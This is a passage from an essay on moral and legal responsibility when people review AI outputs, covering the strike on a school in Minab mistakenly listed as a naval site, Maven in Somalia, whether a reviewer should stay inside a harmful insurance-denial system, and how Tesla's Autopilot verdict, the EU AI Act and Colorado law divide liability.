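But if Bloomberg's report is correct, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 without this help, and the information never reached the people planning the strike. Software would have needed access to that analyst's notes, recent images or the internet, and someone would have had to act on its warning. Reviewers might also stop checking targets that the software did not flag, including any wrong ones it missed. There is still a good case for using AI as an additional check, particularly for fixed buildings, which the military can examine long before a war.

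### Who had control, and who had knowledge?

The analyst who noticed the changes had useful knowledge but apparently little control over the target list. Perhaps the analyst should have warned somebody directly, but it is hard to call not doing so a serious fault without knowing the rules for reporting such changes. The analyst also did more than most people who handled the site.

Those who maintained the database had more control, because they could have corrected the classification. There is a strong case that they should have known it was wrong, since the wall and the playground had been visible for years. They may never have received the analyst's note, but that does not explain why nobody looked at the site again. A clerk with thousands of entries and no instruction to recheck them would have a much better excuse than the managers who let entries go unchecked.

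The reviewers could presumably have objected before the strike, but Albergotti reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent images with older ones. Whether they are to blame depends on whether their job included this comparison and whether they had time for it. Adding reviewers would have helped little if they all consulted the same record. Five reviewers who each catch half of all errors, independently of one another, would together miss only about 3 per cent. But if all five rely on a record that lists a school as a naval facility, they may all miss the error.

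The commander who approved the strike had the clearest formal control. Gary Corn, a former senior military lawyer, said investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. A commander cannot personally research 1,000 buildings, so relying on staff is not a fault in itself, but it becomes one if the commander knew, or should have known, that the staff had not checked the target properly.

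The people who set the pace controlled how much checking was possible. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the school site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

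Senior officials probably did not know about this school. But they could have known that cutting the time and staff for checking targets would make a mistake like this more likely, and that may be enough to blame them if the risk was unreasonable. Their best defence is that acting quickly could prevent Iran from striking back. That might justify a quick decision about a missile launcher that is about to move, but it is much less persuasive for a building that had stood in the same place for years, which staff could have checked before the war.

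Palantir's responsibility depends partly on what it knew about its users. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often expect something different from what a contract says. If Palantir knew that Centcom staff expected Maven to find stale intelligence, it should have corrected them. No public evidence shows that it knew. Adding the tools after the strike suggests that checking for stale intelligence was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that leaving them out was negligent.

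On the available evidence, the strike looks more like a problem of many hands than the responsibility gap Sparrow described, in which a weapon chooses its own target. Records could help establish who did what. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* points out that AI can make the reasons for a recommendation harder to reconstruct, but digital logs can preserve evidence of the moments before an attack. Logs might show whether a reviewer opened the images of the school or only confirmed its place on a list.

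### "Humans make decisions"

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A Pentagon official said that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Centcom, said that a commander would ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer".

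A 2023 Pentagon directive, still in force, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The directive also concerns the design of weapons, and a Tomahawk missile can strike exactly where people aimed it and still hit the wrong target because of a bad recommendation earlier in the targeting process. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 use similar language about AI more generally, but they don't say how much time a person needs or what they must be able to check.

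At a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Military Times, she argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Having all three is close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for an effective check. Mysyshyn wanted tests of whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure.

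Hegseth and Mysyshyn could both be right. A human may have made every lethal decision in Iran, including the one to strike the school, without being able to tell that this target was wrong. Hegseth identified who had the authority to decide. To justify blaming that person for the deaths, the Pentagon would also have to show that they had a reasonable chance to discover the error.

The commission opened the hearing with a case in which human judgement worked. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in the Iraqi city of Kirkuk, encountered two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could see the men himself and stop the attack at once. A reviewer looking at a list of coordinates has much less evidence, and would have needed a recent photograph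 or a map to save the school.

Other witnesses doubted that examining human approval was enough. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said that AI can help verify intelligence and that people set the rules it works under. If commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, a system that stays within it is following their decision. Feldstein also asked how much the Pentagon checks the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

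### Maven's early use in Somalia

Without official data of that kind, outsiders have to compare what they can observe. In November 2026 Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars compiles its records from official statements, news reports, social media and other public sources. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

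| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes fits Maven's purpose of finding more targets and speeding up attacks, but it does not show that Maven caused it.

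The rules also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened that standard. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike. One person involved in the strikes told The Continent that there was "almost no quality control" on vetting (*A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*).

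The comparison has other weaknesses. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the later figures may include deaths from many strikes that did not. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), US Africa Command also disputes reports of civilian deaths, arguing that the armed group al-Shabaab spreads false ones. Better reporting after 2017 could also have raised the count. The figures cast doubt on the idea that Maven made the campaign safer overall, but they cannot show whether more or fewer civilians would have died without it.

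Shabibi also describes a case from 2019 in which Maven's part is clearer. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was the human judgement that it was a threat. Without Maven, though, the commander might not have known the vehicle was there.

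At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. That would allow a better comparison, especially if the Pentagon also recorded what each reviewer saw and which targets they rejected. Casualty reports alone would omit strikes that a reviewer prevented.

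## Should someone stay in the role to soften a harmful system?

When a reviewer rejects a harmful output, the person it would have hurt rarely finds out. A medical director who thinks her company's system denies too much care may still believe she does some good by staying, because someone less careful would approve its decisions if she left.

### The replacement argument

Her reasoning can be set out like this:

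1. If she leaves, the company will replace her with someone who stops fewer wrongful denials.
2. Her refusals take effect, so patients keep care that they would otherwise lose.
3. Her presence does not help the system survive or spread enough to outweigh the denials she stops.
4. If patients are better off with her in the job, she should stay in it.
5. Therefore she should stay.

The first three premises are factual and the fourth is moral. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration. That gives the fourth premise some support, but other considerations could outweigh making a difference.

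Suppose that 100 wrongful denials reach the medical director each month. She stops 30 of them, and her replacement would stop 20, so by staying she prevents only 10 more. Even that depends on what her managers do with her refusals, and on whether her reputation helps the company use the system more widely, which is the effect Green feared from weak human checks.

| Circumstances | Wrongful denials if she stays | Wrongful denials if she leaves | Effect of staying |
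|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal stands | 70 | 80 | 10 fewer |
| Managers reverse half of all refusals | 85 | 90 | 5 fewer |
| Managers tolerate only 20 refusals a month | 80 | 80 | None |
| Her good name lets the system grow by a seventh | 80 | 80 | None |
| Her good name lets the system grow by half | 105 | 80 | 25 more |

In the last two rows she still catches 30 per cent of the wrongful denials, but there are more of them to catch. (These rows assume that the additional patients would have kept their care without the system.)

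The table also assumes that the company can replace her at once. If it could issue no denials during a two-month search for another physician, her departure would prevent 140 wrongful denials. Her less careful successor would then take 14 months to let through 140 more wrongful denials than she would have. A large company would give her files to colleagues, so this matters mainly if several reviewers leave together.

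### Williams's chemist

The best-known version of her dilemma comes from Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and he cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal.

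A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's happiness, would tell George to accept the job. Williams thought this was wrong, and he rejected the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George may have built his life around certain convictions, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to set them aside because other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more happiness. He called this demand an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his convictions.

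Williams thought that other considerations can sometimes outweigh integrity. In his other example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should do it. He suggested that it may matter that the people at risk are actual and present.

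The medical director's position has something in common with both George's and Jim's. Like George, she would spend years doing work she opposes. But her patients are people whose files are on her desk, and they would probably want her to stay, just as Jim's captives beg him to accept. Someone still deciding whether to take the job is closer to George.

The best reply to Williams is that other people may be harmed if George protects his integrity. This reply is stronger in a reviewer's case than in George's, because his effect on future weapons is a guess. If the medical director saves ten patients a month, she needs a better reason for leaving than that the work feels wrong.

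### Glover on making no difference

Two years later, Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) discussed a scientist in George's position who says that someone else will do the research if he does not. Glover found this excuse hard to refute but worrying, since a hired killer could use it too.

Glover began with a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, however small.

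UnitedHealth Group has about 122 medical directors. If each of them speeds up the system a little, each is responsible for part of the additional harm. But Glover treated all-or-nothing outcomes differently. An extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing, and one director's work may also change nothing if the company could issue just as many denials with 121.

Glover looked at side effects in such cases. A scientist who turns the job down may do something more useful instead. His refusal may influence colleagues, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work slowly, he will have to keep deceiving people, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover thought these effects usually count against taking the job, but an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept.

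Glover rejected a stricter rule from Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world, "but not through me". Someone who follows it whatever the consequences keeps their own hands clean while others suffer for it. Glover argued that we can admire a person who refuses and still think the refusal was a mistake.

Williams had already identified a weakness in this approach. People need little evidence to believe in a remote side effect when it supports the respectable answer. A reviewer can easily imagine that her resignation has inspired her colleagues or, if she stays, that her presence restrains them.

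### Arendt on the lesser evil

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, Hannah Arendt (1964) considered officials who kept their jobs under the Nazis and later said they had stayed to prevent something worse. An insurer is nothing like the Nazi regime, but Arendt's objections to this defence concern how people reason when they take part in something they think is wrong, which can also happen in much more ordinary organisations.

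Arendt wrote that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". The persecution of the Jews advanced in small steps, and officials accepted each one, arguing that refusing would make things worse. Similarly, a reviewer might accept a 3 per cent staff target to avoid a stricter one, then accept 1 per cent a year later for the same reason. Arendt also argued that adults who obey an organisation support it, because it could do nothing without them. She defended people who withdrew from public life against the charge of irresponsibility, arguing that people without power cannot be held responsible for events.

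In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, Luban (2021) tests Arendt's view against the careers of two lawyers. Bernhard Lösener handled Jewish affairs at the German interior ministry. He helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws, which stripped Jews of citizenship, and fought to narrow the group the laws covered. Helmuth James von Moltke advised military intelligence on international law and argued openly against criminal orders. Luban concludes that both men saved lives and that neither lost his moral judgement in the way Arendt predicted. He argues that her advice to go home is too easy, because the regime would have collapsed only if a great many people had followed it, and very few would.

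The cases of two unusual men don't show how often people stay in such jobs without being corrupted, and Luban does not claim the men are representative. Lösener's case also shows how easily people can overestimate their own effect. He believed he had talked Himmler into sparing 20,000 people, but Himmler may have had other reasons. He assumed a party zealot would replace him, although his superior was partly on his side. He fought his battles only occasionally over ten years, and he said little about what the job involved the rest of the time. A medical director judging her own effect should count the denials she signed as well as the 30 she stopped.

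Luban thinks staying can be right only for people who keep resisting and have room to do so, which usually requires allies. He warns of what James Thomson, an American official who resigned over the Vietnam War, called the "effectiveness trap". An official in this trap keeps quiet today to have influence over something more important later, and may never speak up. The reviewer whose managers tolerate only 20 refusals a month is particularly likely to fall into it, because each refusal seems to use up one she might need for a sicker patient.

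### Weighing complicity

A reviewer can be right to stay and still do something wrong in the job. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) hold that contributing to another person's wrongdoing remains wrong in itself, even when it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), distinguishes complicity from joint wrongdoing, in which everyone involved is a full wrongdoer. By that distinction, a medical director who knowingly signs a wrongful denial looks like a joint wrongdoer in that case and an accomplice in the rest of what the system does.

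Lepora and Goodin judge an accomplice by four factors:

| Factor | What it covers | The medical director |
|---|---|---|
| Badness | How wrong the main wrongdoing is | Sick people lose care they need |
| Responsibility | How voluntary the contribution was, and what the person knew about it | High if she could afford to leave and knows the system is faulty; lower for an error she could not have spotted |
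| Contribution | How essential, direct and reversible it was, and whether the person helped to plan the wrong | Each denial needs a physician's signature, though not necessarily hers; patients can appeal; she did not design the system |
| Shared purpose | How far the person wants what the wrongdoer wants | Low, because she stays in order to stop denials |

Her good intentions therefore reduce her blame without removing it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the formula, points out that someone who shares none of the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame if the other three factors are present. Kutz is stricter about contribution, since he holds that taking part is enough even if it makes no difference.

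Her responsibility depends a great deal on what she knew. Suppose that of the 70 wrongful denials she lets through, she failed to recognise 50 and knowingly signed the other 20 to avoid a fight with her managers. The 50 may be honest mistakes, but in the other 20 cases she let patients be harmed to keep her job. She saves ten more patients than her replacement would, yet those ten cannot forgive her on behalf of the 20. Luban similarly argues that although Lösener's work both caused and reduced persecution, the two effects do not cancel out. At the least, she owes the 20 patients whatever help she can still give, such as telling them clearly how to appeal.

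### When the argument fails

The argument for staying fails most clearly when others overrule the reviewer. Physicians at naviHealth rejected most of the extensions that coordinators requested, so a coordinator who stayed to win extensions was probably achieving much less than she hoped. A coordinator whose approvals were upheld had a much better reason to stay.

The argument for staying is also weak if nobody has measured the difference the reviewer makes. Most reviewers can believe they are more careful than whoever would replace them, but they cannot all be more careful than average. Even good records can mislead. If two equally careful reviewers each saw 100 wrongful denials a month and caught about a quarter of them on average, their monthly totals would differ by ten or more in over one month in ten, by chance alone. Several months of results would be better evidence, particularly if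 both reviewers had read the same files and someone else had judged which denials were wrong. A reviewer who cannot arrange this can at least record her refusals and find out how many are later overturned.

Politicians use the same argument to defend arms sales. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* describes British politicians who said that arming Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen gave Britain influence, which it used more benignly than other suppliers would have. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) argues that such sales often make victims worse off, contrary to the general claim that they don't. A seller who profits from a sale has an obvious motive to believe that it leaves victims no worse off, and a reviewer who needs the salary has the same motive to believe this about staying in the role.

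Staying may also require silence, which is harmful if, as the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege, most appeals succeed but hardly any patients appeal. Suppose the medical director leaves, and 80 patients a month wrongly lose care. If her public account led 14 per cent of them to appeal and nine in ten of those appeals succeeded, about ten patients a month would get their care back, as many as she would have helped by staying. She is unlikely to achieve that alone, though she might if a newspaper or a patients' group took up her evidence. This is a reason to leave only if she intends to speak publicly.

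Finally, the role may exist to make the system look respectable. A company might want a respected physician's name on its denials while giving her no time to read them. Her private objections do little to change that impression, because outsiders see only that she works there. Even Friedrich Reck, a diarist who hated the Nazis, wrongly counted Moltke among the men who had lent the regime their respectability. One useful test is whether the company would keep the role if refusals began to cost it serious money.

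Companies sometimes hide the people who review an AI system's output. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that systems sold as autonomous often depend on unseen workers, such as content moderators and junior operators on short contracts, who correct the output and may be exposed to liability. These workers can prevent harm each day while making the system look safer than it is.

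### The cost to the reviewer

*Moral injury* is lasting distress that comes from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea in *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994), emphasising betrayal by people in authority. Brett Litz and colleagues gave the broader definition above in a 2009 paper on war veterans. Moral injury differs from exhaustion, which a holiday or a lighter caseload might relieve. A reviewer could work reasonable hours and still be unable to forgive herself for the denials she signed. Most early research concerned soldiers, so it is uncertain how common moral injury is among insurance claim reviewers.

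Glover took this kind of cost seriously even though he judged acts by their consequences. He thought that a scientist who did weapons research for subtle utilitarian reasons might still feel disgusted with himself, and that people generally need some self-respect to keep acting morally. A reviewer who despises herself may start to skim files because reading them has become painful. Her refusals could fall from 30 to 20, which would remove the reason for staying.

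The personal sacrifice involved in staying also limits what we can demand. MacAskill finds it plausible that nobody has a duty to make too great a sacrifice. A medical director who saves ten patients a month may therefore do something admirable by staying, but she does not wrong those patients if she leaves because the work is making her ill. The same reasoning applies to somebody who cannot afford to resign, as George could hardly afford to refuse. But neither illness nor financial need excuses signing denials that she could safely have refused to sign.

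### Objecting, reporting and leaving

Besides staying or leaving, a reviewer can refuse particular outputs, object to the system as a whole, or report it to someone outside the organisation. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the possibility of leaving can make a complaint more effective. Managers have more reason to listen to a physician who might resign than to one who has said she never will.

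A reviewer who stays because she can see the harm has a particular duty to tell someone about it. The philosopher Michael Davis defended a version of this duty in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), arguing that people must reveal serious wrongdoing by their organisation when they have good reason to think their own work will contribute to it if they keep quiet. This applies well to a medical director who has found a pattern of wrongful denials, because the company cannot issue them without physicians like her, but not to a coordinator who has only heard rumours.

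Reporting inside the organisation first usually makes sense, since managers may not know about the problem and may be able to fix it quickly. The report has to reach somebody who can act, and the analyst's note about the school in Minab apparently never did. A written report with dates, examples and the outcome of each refusal is harder to lose or deny. If managers do nothing and patients are still being seriously harmed, she has a strong case for going to a regulator while protecting patients' privacy.

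People also argue for working at a leading AI company on the grounds that an insider could sound the alarm. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that argues against taking such jobs, is sympathetic to the idea that somebody should be in a position to do this but doubts that it justifies joining. That doubt seems reasonable for someone who has no plan, because an insider who hasn't decided what would count as an emergency, or whom to tell, can keep waiting for a clearer sign.

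A reviewer can guard against this, and against the gradual change that Arendt described, by deciding in advance when she would leave. She might plan to resign if managers reverse more than half of her refusals for three months, or if they order her to stop keeping records. She should share these conditions with a friend outside the company, who will more easily notice when she starts making excuses.

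## How does the law divide responsibility, and what does that encourage?

A medical director may be sued over a denial she signed. A person can be liable without being to blame, but someone has to bear every part of the loss, so a rule that spares the reviewer leaves someone else to pay, sometimes the victim. Liability rules also affect how reviewers behave, because people who fear a lawsuit tend to choose the decision that is easiest to defend.

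### Four ways to divide a loss

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug, a nurse approves it, and the patient suffers a loss of $100,000. A jury finds the nurse 20 per cent at fault for not checking the chart, the hospital 30 per cent for giving her too many patients, and the developer 50 per cent for poor testing.

Under *proportionate liability*, each of the three owes only their own share. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the patient loses the developer's $50,000 share. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can demand the full $100,000 from any one of the three, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares. The patient will probably choose the hospital, which then bears the risk that the developer cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues give a harsh example in which a defendant with 1 per cent of the fault has to pay nearly everything because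 it has the most money.

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The hospital would owe the nurse's $20,000 as well as its own $30,000. The nurse usually remains legally liable, but patients have little reason to sue her. The rule generally does not cover independent contractors, such as many doctors in American hospitals.

Under *strict liability* for products, the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. A developer that had tested its system well could still owe the full $100,000. Some legal systems, but not all, would reduce that sum because the nurse and the hospital were also at fault.

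| Rule | Nurse owes | Hospital owes | Developer owes | Patient receives if the developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | $100,000, if the hospital can pay |
| Vicarious, with proportionate shares | Little in practice | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Strict, against the developer alone | Nothing | Nothing | $100,000 | Nothing, unless the patient also sues the others |

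Most legal systems combine these rules. A patient might sue the developer over a defective product and the hospital for its nurse's negligence in the same case.

The victim's own fault matters too, especially when the reviewer and the victim are the same person. Suppose a user approves an AI agent's command and loses business records worth $100,000. If a jury puts 45 per cent of the fault on the user, ordinary *comparative negligence* reduces the award to $55,000. Many American states also have a cut-off, so that a victim with half or more of the fault gets nothing. A few states still apply *contributory negligence*, under which a victim with even 1 per cent of the fault gets nothing. In a state with a 50 per cent cut-off, five more points of fault would cost this user the remaining $55,000. That risk is serious because mock jurors often moved an AI's share of the blame onto users and victims.

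Nguyen and colleagues suggest an exception that would keep joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when a developer is bankrupt, and partly protect them when jurors shift blame between defendants. But the exception covers careless users as well as companies, so a reviewer with savings could have to pay the share of a deployer that has no money.

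### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in the Florida Keys using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, when he dropped his phone and looked for it on the floor. The car ran a stop sign at 65 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was on the loop because he was the driver supervising Autopilot.

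In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million. Tesla's share is about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and go beyond the victim's loss. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. His share is about $86 million, and the judgment does not require Tesla to pay any of it. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the whole $129 million.

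The plaintiffs mainly criticized how Tesla had set up the driver's role. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), they argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to check that drivers were paying attention, and chose a name that exaggerated what the software could do. Tesla replied that no system of this kind could have prevented the crash. The jury evidently thought that a careless driver and a careless manufacturer could both be at fault, a question the court in the criminal case over the Tempe crash never had the chance to decide.

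The percentages are weak evidence of how much blame each party deserved. They had to add up to 100, and McGee was not on trial. Tesla had a reason to blame him, and the plaintiffs had a reason to play down his part because each percentage point they shifted to Tesla would bring them another $1.29 million.

The outcome also depended on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School points out that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the Tesla drivers. If McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla, a 67–33 split would have left him with no compensation in most states, even though Tesla's design would have been just as defective.

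The verdict is now on appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), and in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the result. In the motion she rejected, Tesla (2025) made the intervening-agent argument, calling McGee the "sole cause" of the injuries. It also argued that Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla itself owes, which would reduce them to about $127 million. Tesla was still asking the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the verdict on 9 November, as Curley reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

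Outside groups disagree about what the verdict would encourage. A manufacturers' association says the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such verdicts give companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Tesla owes compensation only for its own part in the crash, not for McGee's, which weakens the manufacturers' objection. Tesla also could have restricted where Autopilot worked without controlling how anyone drove.

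### European rules on human decision points

The European Union regulates the reviewer's role more directly. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for an effective check, and they fall on the organisations that control the reviewer's tools and working conditions.

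Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, companies can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, as long as they do not significantly change its design. Some reviewers may therefore work for years with systems that companies were not required to design for oversight.

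The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy". A deployer could therefore meet its training duty and still have reviewers who do not understand the system. This change may matter less than it seems, because the Pakistani physicians who took a 20-hour course were still misled by wrong advice.

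The AI Act relies on regulators and fines, so an injured person needs another law to get compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Courts may presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if someone else's mistake contributed to the damage, though it can try to recover money from that person under national law. In the hospital example, the developer could not reduce the patient's $100,000 by pointing out that a nurse had approved the dose.

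The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It would help the hospital's patient, but not someone who wrongly lost a job or a loan. It probably wouldn't have covered Frances Walter's life savings either.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants not covered by the Product Liability Directive now depend on national law and may have to work out what went wrong inside a system they cannot examine. It will often be easier to prove that a reviewer signed something without reading it, so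 claimants have a reason to focus on that person.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. A company might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each output.

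In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies that score people to leave all responsibility with those who use the scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say that it decided nothing, while the lender could not explain how the agency had reached the score.

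This partly answers Green's complaint that policies against "solely" automated decisions allow flawed tools as long as a person is involved. A nominal reviewer no longer keeps a system outside Article 22, and the developer has duties of its own. But the court did not say exactly how much reliance is too much. A lender can show that its staff think for themselves by recording what else they considered and how often they departed from the score. Honest records would be useful, but keeping them might also encourage staff to override a few scores for appearances.

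### Colorado's rule on relative fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect. From 1 January 2027, it covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. If someone sues for unlawful discrimination over such a decision, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer "based on their relative fault".

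Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the developer 40 per cent at fault and the employer 60 per cent. The developer owes $40,000 and the employer $60,000. A contract that made the employer repay the developer's $40,000 would generally be void, so a large software company could not use its bargaining power to pass its liability to a small customer. The reviewer is not mentioned in the rule on dividing fault, and the reviewer's mistakes would presumably count as the employer's.

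A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. That seems fair to a developer that warns its customers honestly, but it also gives every developer a reason to describe the intended uses narrowly, even if its salespeople privately suggest broader ones. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* predicts that documentation, contracts and supplier management will be central to compliance.

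Colorado law defines human review in unusual detail. After an unfavourable decision, a person can ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must offer if commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision, and knowledge of the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". A medical director who signed a denial without opening the file would not meet these requirements.

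That requirement would not help Walter, though, because health insurers and providers covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the act. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the act for having so many exemptions and for letting only the state's attorney general enforce the duties to give notice and offer review. People can still sue for discrimination under existing law.

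Enforcement may also start late. The company xAI challenged the earlier law in court, and Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* describes an agreed order in that case that also affects the replacement law. Under the order, the attorney general will not act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, and xAI can wait to make that request until the state has adopted its final rules. Those rules were still unfinished in late October, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

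### Does liability push reviewers to agree?

A reviewer who rejects a correct output leaves evidence for the patient's lawyer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), who asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Participants read one of five versions:

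| What the jurors read | Share who found the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | About 56% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% |
| The AI also found nothing, and jurors learned how often such results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI flagged a bleed | 72.9% |
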